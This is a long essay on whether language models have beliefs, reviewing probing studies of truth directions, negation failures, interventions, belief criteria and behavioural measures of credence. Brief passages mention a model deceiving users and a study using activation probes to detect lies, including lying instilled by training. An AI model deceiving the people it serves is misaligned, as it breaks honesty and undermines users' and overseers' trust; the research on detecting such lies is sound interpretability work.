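In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first classifiers for truth, which Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, roughly half of them true. They ran each statement through OPT 6.7b, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the last word. Their classifier was a small neural network, so it could use patterns that a weighted sum would miss. They trained it on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, to see whether what it had learned applied to a new subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97% depending on the subject and the layer.

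This method needs people to label the statements first. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way round this in 2022, which they called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Exactly one sentence in each pair is true, so if a probe gives the probability that a sentence is true, its outputs p₁ and p₂ for the pair should add up to 1. Training minimises

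(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. The formula makes no use of the right answers, yet Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80%, slightly better than they got by asking the models directly. They did much worse on GPT-J, the only model in their study with the design that LLaMA and the GPT series share, where accuracy averaged 62.1%.

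Levinstein and Herrmann tried the search on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, although about half of each were true. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A probe that detected what most people believe would also satisfy the formula as well as one that detected truth, because people who accept a sentence usually reject its negation.

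### The difference of means

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences and a simpler probe. They used fixed templates to generate most of their statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

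Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model might store whether a statement is true. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied activations one at a time from the second run into the first. The answer TRUE became more likely when they copied activations at the city's name, at the very end of the text, or at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They suspected that the activations at that last word and full stop represented whether the statement was true, and they trained their probes there.

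Their truth direction is just the difference between two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ is the average for false ones. The numbers in θ are the probe's weights. Logistic regression, the more common method, adjusts the weights to separate the two groups as well as possible. This can tilt the direction away from truth to avoid interference from an unrelated feature, such as topic. If that feature is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out of the difference of means.

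Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger models. Wording cannot explain this accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that used only short word sequences scored 49% on the same transfer, compared with 97% for the published probes.

The probes might instead detect plausible text, since true sentences are often likely ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended with either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on Spanish translations, where truth and probability are strongly correlated, but did worse than chance on some other datasets. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on truth generalised better, so they must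 have been detecting more than plausibility.

### Changing the model's answers

Walker, Humayun and colleagues prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that in a simple class of networks, later layers can erase a difference that is clear in earlier ones. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the LLaMA-2 models used the truth direction θ by changing their activations. They gave the models two labelled Spanish translations and a third without a label, and added θ to the activations when the third translation was false or subtracted it when it was true.

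They measured the result by the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE. Suppose this difference is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and that adding θ raises it to 0.4 for false statements. That increase of 1.2 is three quarters of the 1.6 gap between false and true statements, so the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 would mean the model answered TRUE to false statements as confidently as it normally does to true ones.

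| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

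A direction found using only sentences about cities could largely reverse a model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the logistic regression direction hardly changed the answers. A probe can evidently be accurate even when its direction has little influence on the output.

The result is less clear-cut in the last row of the table, where a direction for plausible text did nearly as well as the truth direction from cities at making the smaller model accept false translations, even though plausibility is a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are nearly always the likelier ones. If so, the intervention shows that the model uses something close to truth, but Spanish vocabulary is a poor test of whether it is truth or plausibility.

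*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that training a model to predict the next word could lead it to separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict text better if it distinguishes the two kinds. A one-layer model trained on artificial data with this property quickly memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, it came to separate true from false along a direction in its internal representations, which improved its predictions.

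### Why probes failed on negated sentences

All this depends on the probes detecting truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann had found a simple case in which the early ones did not. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had been trained on almost no negated sentences, and they tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy at the last layer fell from 82.6% on the original statements to 40.8% on the negated ones. The classifier did worse than chance in five of the six tests, which covered two subjects at three layers each. They concluded that it had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

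Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed in 2024 that there are two directions. Activations move along one of them, G, according to whether the statement is true. They also move along the other, P, according to whether it is true, but in the opposite sense when the statement is negated. An idealised version of the account makes the failure easy to calculate. Let the activation for a statement be

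t(G + pP)

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Let G and P be perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2.

If a researcher trains a probe on affirmative sentences alone, the true ones have the activation G + P and the false ones −(G + P), so the difference of means points along G + P. The score is the dot product of this direction and the activation. Because G and P are perpendicular, the cross terms vanish and the score is t(1² + p × 2²), or t(1 + 4p).

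| Statement | Activation | Score along G + P | Score along G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany (true) | G + P | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany (false) | −G − P | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany (true) | G − P | −3 | +1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany (false) | −G + P | +3 | −1 |

A probe along G classifies every sentence correctly. The probe along G + P gets the affirmative sentences right but every negated sentence wrong, because P is longer than G. If the lengths were swapped, true negated sentences would score +3 and the same training would produce a probe that worked on both kinds.

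A natural interpretation of the second direction, P, is that it tracks whether the capital and the country belong together. In the example, activations lie on the positive side of P whenever the sentence mentions Berlin and Germany, whether or not it contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a feature like this, which they called "close association", might interfere with truth probes. A state that tracks association would not support the first premise, so the argument against dispositionalism has to rely on G.

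A researcher can isolate G by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. P then cancels, because the true sentences average (G + P)/2 + (G − P)/2 = G. This probably explains why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained on statements and their opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann also added negated sentences, but accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They added just 550 to about 16,000 affirmative sentences, which in the idealised example would leave P almost intact.

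Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in four models from the LLaMA and Gemma families. A summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that their method, which learns G and P separately, classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. When a reader asked whether G might be a mixture of narrower features, Bürger replied that they could not rule it out without testing every possible change in the sentences. G did carry over to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

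The problem persists in newer models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements about cities ranked the negated ones in the wrong order. Probes could still separate true from false negated statements perfectly, so the activations contained the answer, even though the models' replies reflected it weakly or got it backwards.

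### How the direction changes across layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer, where most earlier studies had chosen one. They used four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and nine tasks of increasing difficulty. Six of the tasks were about cities:

- a plain statement of which country a city is in
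- a negated statement
- two statements joined by "and"
- a count over two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"
- a count over five cities
- counts for two countries at once over six cities

The other three tasks were sums with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for non-negated statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes had an AUC close to 0 on negated statements. By the middle layers, they worked on both.

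Bürger and colleagues' two directions account for the change. Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each direction. At layer 7, P accounted for about 0.38 of it and G for about 0.1. The shares were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and by layer 16 G accounted for more. The model seems to first work out whether a city and a country belong together, and later combine this with the "not". The two-direction pattern is therefore a stage in how the model processes a sentence.

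Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for plain and negated city statements pointed opposite ways in early layers, were perpendicular somewhat later, and finally aligned. The idealised example predicts this pattern because its directions, G + P and G − P, point mostly apart when P is longer than G, are perpendicular when G and P are equally long, and point mostly together when G is longer.

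The middle layers also matter when a statement comes with other text. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Someone who probed only an early layer could easily conclude that a model had no stable truth direction.

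### What still fails to transfer

Poulis and colleagues found clear limits to how well truth probes generalize, even in later layers. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes for plain city statements worked well on negated and joined statements, and on counts over two cities, which a model can check as two separate facts. They did much worse on counts over three or more cities. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on the longer counts reached 0.82. The activations thus contained a good deal of information about whether the longer counts were right, but in a different direction.

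Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. But the same probes transferred to the simpler statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96. The direction seems to work across very different subjects, as long as the model can check the statement in one or two steps.

Instructions also changed the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a city statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction for the bare statement. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements failed badly on the new activations. Different ways of asking for a verdict produced similar directions, and with such a question, the arithmetic probes transferred even better to simple facts. Dropping "Answer" while keeping the question largely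 restored the original direction. This may be because a model about to answer has to prepare its next word, so its activation at that point may reflect the coming answer as well as the truth of the statement.

Poulis and colleagues examined only the last word position, so they would have missed a truth representation stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the probes' failures. Because they did not analyse the models' answers, their results do not show whether the models could do the counts and sums on which the probes failed.

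### Rewording the sentences

When a probe fails on a new kind of sentence, the model may still separate true from false along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this ambiguity by training a new probe each time they altered the sentences. If a probe trained on misspelt sentences can't classify other misspelt sentences, a change of format can't explain the failure. The most likely explanation is that the activations no longer separate true from false clearly. Retraining therefore tests the model's internal states rather than how well an old probe transfers, but truth information could still exist at another position or require a more powerful probe to detect.

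Haller and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used software to add typos and stray punctuation to sentences, rearrange them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translate them into French and Spanish, all of which should leave the meaning unchanged. They also negated sentences and reversed the labels to match.

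To compare these changes on one scale, they measured how unexpected each sentence was to the model. The measure, called perplexity, is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(word | earlier words))

for a sentence of N words or word pieces. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Text that resembles the training data usually has low perplexity, and Haller and colleagues confirmed this for OLMo, whose training data is public.

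Every method reached an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original wording, but the AUC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as a slope, with more negative values meaning a steeper decline. The slope was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's. For the neural networks, the decline was steeper on harder material, reaching −1.76 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects.

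Negation was an exception and hardly affected the retrained neural-network probes. This supports the view that the earlier failures came from the training sentences and not from the model. Translation had the opposite pattern, barely raising perplexity but sharply reducing the AUC, so unfamiliar wording is not the whole explanation.

Haller and colleagues also used a measure based only on the model's outputs. They gave the model six worked examples, asked whether a new statement was true, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This measure declined more steeply than the probes did, with a slope of −0.64. In Llama 3.1 8B, rewording therefore weakened both the model's disposition to give the right verdict and the internal separation between true and false. The decline by itself does not favour either theory, since a representationalist can say that the belief has become less stable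 and a dispositionalist can say that the model now fits the stereotype less well.

The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline of all by the neural-network probe, at −1.53, but its answers were, if anything, slightly more robust than those of smaller models. Its internal knowledge may therefore be less brittle than the probe results suggest. Each activation in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model contains 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in the 8-billion-parameter version, so a flexible probe can more easily fit chance patterns in its training set. The larger model may also compute whether a statement is true at a position other than the statement's last word.

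### Larger models and different kinds of truth

More recent work on large models suggests that both general and narrow truth directions exist. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of claim: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour that people generally consider right or wrong. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of claim had an AUC above 0.95, and they also worked well on the other kinds. They did much worse when the falsehoods came from a model agreeing with a mistaken user, but a direction trained on all the cases together worked on all of them.

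This last result is weaker evidence of a shared state than it looks. Suppose a model encodes the truth of city statements along one direction, A, and the truth of sums along a perpendicular direction, B. A probe along A + B would classify both correctly, because city statements move its score through A and sums move it through B, even though the researcher combined the two directions and the model did not. Transfer to a kind of claim absent from the training set is better evidence, since a probe along A alone would be useless for sums. On this test, the five kinds of claim do seem to share something.

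Ying and colleagues also separated the general directions from the narrow ones. They trained a probe on all the kinds of claim together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then removed directions that only some of the kinds shared. Probes trained on what remained could still classify their own kind of claim but were close to chance on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting activations along most of the narrow directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while shifting them along the general one slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones that actually affect the model's answers.

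Small models also share some structure. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared the truth directions for different categories of fact in fourteen small models. The directions were arranged in much the same way across the models, but this arrangement was absent before the first layer. The models therefore seem to produce it through their own processing rather than take it from the words.

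Truth probes seem to work better in larger models. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a probe in Marks and Tegmark's study trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" was 7% accurate on "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter one. The probe in the smaller model had presumably learned to detect whether x was larger than y, which gives the wrong answer when "smaller" replaces "larger". The probe in the larger model did only about as well as chance, but Marks and Tegmark's plots show true and false sentences of both kinds separating along a common direction in that model. Evidence from still larger models comes mostly from research on lying. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 31 models with up to a trillion parameters and found that activation probes detected lies better in more capable models when a prompt had told the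 model to lie, but much less well when the lying came from training.

### How general the truth-tracking state is

The first premise holds for short factual statements in ordinary wording that a model can check in a step or two. In many models, middle-layer activations near the end of such a statement differ according to whether it is true. Wording, plausibility and association do not fully explain the difference, which extends across subjects as different as geography and simple arithmetic. In the LLaMA-2 models, changing the activations along the direction that separates true from false statements also changed the answer.

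The evidence does not support a single direction that tracks truth for everything a model can assess. Longer counts and sums need separate probes, and asking the model for a verdict can rotate the direction by almost 90 degrees. The premise requires only that some states track truth, so a group of overlapping directions would satisfy it. The lack of a single direction would be a greater problem for a representationalist who hoped to find one place where a model marks a proposition as true.

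It's also uncertain whether the states track truth or general agreement. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The best evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions and one of four question sets that Haller and colleagues used. Their probes separated true from false TruthfulQA answers well above chance, with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original wording. This suggests that activations contain information about truth even where common opinion is wrong. But they trained those probes on the correct answers to similar questions, so the probes may have learned how a careful correction differs in style from a popular myth.

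## When a truth-tracking state counts as a belief

A state can track something without being a belief about it, as the mercury level in a thermometer tracks the temperature. The second premise of the argument against dispositionalism is that the truth-tracking states inside language models play the role of belief. To test this premise, we need to know what a state must do to play that role.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, which later studies have adopted. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more sense it makes to treat the state as a belief. For each condition, the probing experiments include a case that fails it.

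| Condition | What the state must do | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs | The feature that contrast-consistent search found in LLaMA 30b, which was right only 50% to 57% of the time |
| Coherence | Give consistent verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences | The feature behind Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which mostly did worse than chance on negated sentences |
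| Uniformity | Represent truth in the same way whatever the subject | The narrow directions in Llama-3.3-70B, which worked for one kind of claim and were close to chance on others |
| Use | Help to determine the output as a belief would | The logistic regression direction in LLaMA-2-13B, which classified translations well but hardly changed the model's answers |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, but only on questions that the model should be able to answer. They compare the researcher to someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, or she could never connect his words to the world. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, which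 would allow for a model that had learned from misleading text. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to check, and because true beliefs are what would explain a model's success.

Researchers can check a state's coherence even when nobody knows which claims are true. The number of stars in the Milky Way cannot be both even and odd, so a state that marked "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true would be incoherent.

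Uniformity is the least plausible requirement for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because if every subject needed its own probe, researchers could not find out what a model believed about a new subject. But the model might still have beliefs about both cities and sums, even if researchers had this problem. They accept that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. The mixture of general and narrow truth directions in current models is therefore a weak objection to the second premise.

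Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They trained probes both on whole activations and on the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but this is weaker evidence of uniformity than if the probes had worked on a subject absent from their training data.

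### Why the test for use involves dispositions

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. The model can recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers at least some protection, she has evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

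The experiment tests the model's dispositions by showing what it would recommend if the state were different. The researcher also needs to know that the newspaper is the right answer for someone who has stopped believing that umbrellas work. If the model had recommended the apple, the intervention would still have changed the output, but not in the way a change of belief would. She distinguishes the two cases using her knowledge of how believers act, which Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype.

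Representationalists can accept all this, since most already hold that a representation must have the right role to be a belief. But then no one can establish the second premise by looking at activations alone.

Testing for use also brings back Chisholm's difficulty with behaviourism. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model trying to deceive a user benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but its output will be quite different. Testing for use is much easier with grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is", whatever the model's goals. With beliefs, how the output should change depends on what else is going on in the model, and nobody has a good overall account of that.

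### Truth, plausibility and common opinion

A state could meet all four conditions fairly well and still represent something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein list several properties that coincide with truth on any usable set of settled facts, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. To rule out one of these properties, researchers need statements on which it differs from truth.

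| Statement | True? | Likely wording? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes | Yes |

Negated sentences like the two about Paris separate truth from plausibility and helped Marks and Tegmark show that their probes detected more than plausible text. Popular misconceptions, such as the one about bats, separate truth from common opinion. A cleaner test than the TruthfulQA results would be to train a probe only on uncontroversial statements and then check whether it classified "Bats are blind" as true.

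Expert opinion is harder to separate from truth, because researchers rely on experts to label the statements. Arithmetic may help. Nobody has ever written down most long sums, so a state that tracked only what people say would not indicate whether they are correct. Poulis and colleagues found transfer from one-step sums to facts about cities, which is therefore some evidence against the view that the state tracks common opinion, though simple sums appear in a lot of text. The same probes struggled on longer sums, which are less likely to appear anywhere.

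To count as a belief, an internal state must also be able to misrepresent the world when the believer is mistaken. Schwitzgebel imagines a nurse's assistant robot that leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while the robot is away. If the robot goes back to the drawer at pill time and tells people the pills are there, it is natural to say that it believes they are. An internal state that played the role of this belief would have to represent the pills as still being in the drawer. Probes trained on correct answers are badly suited to finding such a state, because wherever the model is mistaken, the labels don't match what it takes to be true. A better method is to teach a model something false and check whether the state changes to match.

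Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a doubt about whether language models have beliefs that no dataset could settle. A belief is defective if it is false. For example, someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake that someone merely imagining it has not. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a model trained only on text aren't defective when false, because their function is to help predict the next word, and a false but simple picture of the world might sometimes do that better than a true one. They think later training can change this. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, its states may acquire truth as a goal and so become beliefs.

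This argument may rule out human beliefs as well. Herrmann and Levinstein point out, against a related sceptical argument, that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth at least some of the time. If a state's standard of correctness always came from the process that shaped it, human beliefs would have the wrong standard too. The argument doesn't affect a dispositional theory like Schwitzgebel's, because on that theory it doesn't matter how a believer came to have the right dispositions.

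### Disbelief and having no view

Disbelieving a claim is different from having no view about it. Someone who has never heard of Bissau believes neither that it is in Congo nor that it is somewhere else. A probe that sorts every statement into true or false cannot capture this difference.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third category to true and false. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, false if what the model has learned supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if neither has enough support. They assembled about 22,700 statements in three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half were negated. For the third category they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate",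 so that no model could have learned the answer.

The study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Its own probe examines every word of a statement, not just the last. The statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the word "Latvia", so training looks for the signal only from that word on. Three classifiers look for signs that a statement is true, false or neither, and a final step combines their scores into three probabilities.

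Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this probe with older ones on several criteria. *Correlation* measures how well a probe does on new statements from the dataset it was trained on, and *generalization* measures how well it does on the other datasets. *Manipulation* requires that shifting activations along the probe's direction change the model's output. *Locality* requires that this change mainly affect words relevant to truth.

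The older probes did moderately well on correlation but transferred poorly. Even when they could give no verdict, they often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. Asking the models directly gave lopsided results. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, called too many statements false. The new probe transferred best. The older probes' poor transfer conflicts less than it seems to with earlier evidence that truth directions generalise, because a probe that separates true from false perfectly can still fail this test by misclassifying statements about invented things.

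Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites, and concluded that models do not encode the two symmetrically. But the third category could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 2), where the second number reflects how unfamiliar the names are. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites. But subtracting the mean of all other statements from the mean of the true ones gives the direction (1.5, −1), and doing the same for the false ones gives (−1.5, −1). The cosine between these directions is −0.38, whereas exact opposites would give −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train their probes differently, but the same problem can arise.

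The separate signal for "neither" might likewise be a response to strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their results need checking against more natural cases of ignorance. Until that is done, it is unclear whether the models' states distinguish disbelief from having no view.

### What interventions can and cannot show

To test manipulation and locality, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped each sentence just before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the activation at that point either along a probe's direction or against it. They then measured the change in the logarithm of the probability of the right ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

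(R₊ − R₋) − (C₊ − C₋)

where R is the change for the right ending, C is the change for the random one, and the signs give the direction of the shift. Suppose the right ending changes by +0.5 and −0.4, and the random one by +0.3 and −0.3. The effect is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Subtracting the change for the random ending removes any general disturbance that the shift causes.

They took the absolute value of this effect and divided it by the variation their statistical model left unexplained. At the strongest setting, the result was 0.439 for the new probe, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.155 for the difference of means. Bürger and colleagues' method thus had almost as much influence as the new probe, although it was much worse at classifying statements. Marks and Tegmark found the reverse for logistic regression in LLaMA-2-13B.

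Even a large effect would not show that a model normally uses the state. In the Riga example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the shift at a point where, by their own account, the sentence could not yet carry any signal of truth, so they were adding something the model would not ordinarily have had there. A strong shift can also produce activations unlike any that normal text produces, and later layers may respond to them in unusual ways. And when the task is to answer TRUE or FALSE, the shift might make one of those words more likely without affecting anything else that depends on the statement.

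*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a more convincing example, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes identified from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the state for particular squares, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Changing a square affects which moves are legal in specific ways, so the edits are unlikely to have worked by accident. Their success is evidence against the possibility that the activations held only a record of the moves, and that the probe had learned to work out the board from it.

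For truth directions, the equivalent would be to change one state and check its effect on many outputs, such as advice, explanations and inferences. Researchers could also erase the state and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledged in 2024 that no comprehensive tests of this kind existed.

### Belief and acceptance

Even a state that a model regularly relies on may not be a belief. A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that acceptance could pass the tests researchers use for belief, because it also affects output, can concern any topic and has to be reasonably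 coherent.

Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer might stop treating her client as innocent if he asked her for a loan. Friedman and Duede conclude that to tell the two apart, researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in many contexts, varying the evidence and the stakes. They doubt that probes can draw such fine distinctions, and think that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project. They argue that probes would have similar trouble if a model's beliefs were fragmented, so that different contexts brought out different beliefs.

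This is a good objection to probing in a single context, as most of the experiments have done, but it may not rule out probes altogether. A researcher could apply the same probe repeatedly, keeping the evidence fixed while making the consequences of a mistake more serious. If the score changed, the state would look more like acceptance than belief. The main obstacle is that extra text can rotate the truth direction, as Poulis and colleagues found, so the score might change even if the model's view had not.

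Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier to decide whether a model has beliefs if representationalism is correct than if belief depends only on behaviour. We have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but we have perfect access to what happens inside them. Researchers can also restart a model from the same point with a single activation changed, which nobody can do with a person.

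But we cannot learn what the numbers are for from perfect access to them alone. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to conclude that flight exists. Internal access is most useful once behaviour has suggested what to look for. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that a representation is not enough by itself, because it must play the right role in the wider system. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they still find the evidence on whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions inconclusive.

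### Belief measured from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Economists often measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder still included bets in the experiment where they inferred degrees of belief from models' answers.

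In each of the three domains, the model answered 16 questions about a case, of which three were for a probability judgement and 13 for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three equivalent questions. For example, in one question the model had to act if the probability was above a third. Another offered a bet that would gain two points or lose one, and another penalised a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. Anyone trying to do as well as possible on average should make the same decision in all three.

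Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number, z, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the equation

logit(chance of yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are constants for each question. If b is 1 and a is 0.69, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is a third. It says yes 67% of the time when z is 0.5, and 33% of the time when z is 0.2. If b is 5 and a is 3.47, the turning point is the same, but the chances become 97% and 3%. Less capable models' answers depended only loosely on z, while the most capable models came closer to a sharp threshold.

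For highly capable models, z inferred from one group of answers explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the others. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. The predictions also remained accurate for the most capable models when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation in two domains and applied it to the third. They were less accurate for less capable models, which were often more reluctant to act when a decision took the form of a bet. This added reluctance was largely absent in the strongest models.

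These results also help answer Friedman and Duede's objection, because the questions varied the stakes. A missed case could be 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a model's view of the facts had shifted with the stakes, as acceptance would, its decisions should not have fitted a single value of z together with the thresholds it was supposed to use. The strongest models' decisions came close to fitting. However, the stakes were imaginary, and the experiment covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

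The trend with capability suggests that many of the faults Schwitzgebel found in the models of March 2025 were temporary. Besides Claude's confusion about iron and cobalt, he reported that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said waffles were better than eggs, sometimes said the opposite, and sometimes would not choose. He also complained that users could easily get a model to say something and later retract it. Smolin and Wilder's results answer the complaint about incoherence better than the one about retraction, because they asked their questions separately and nobody argued with the model. They also found that when two of the models reasoned several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

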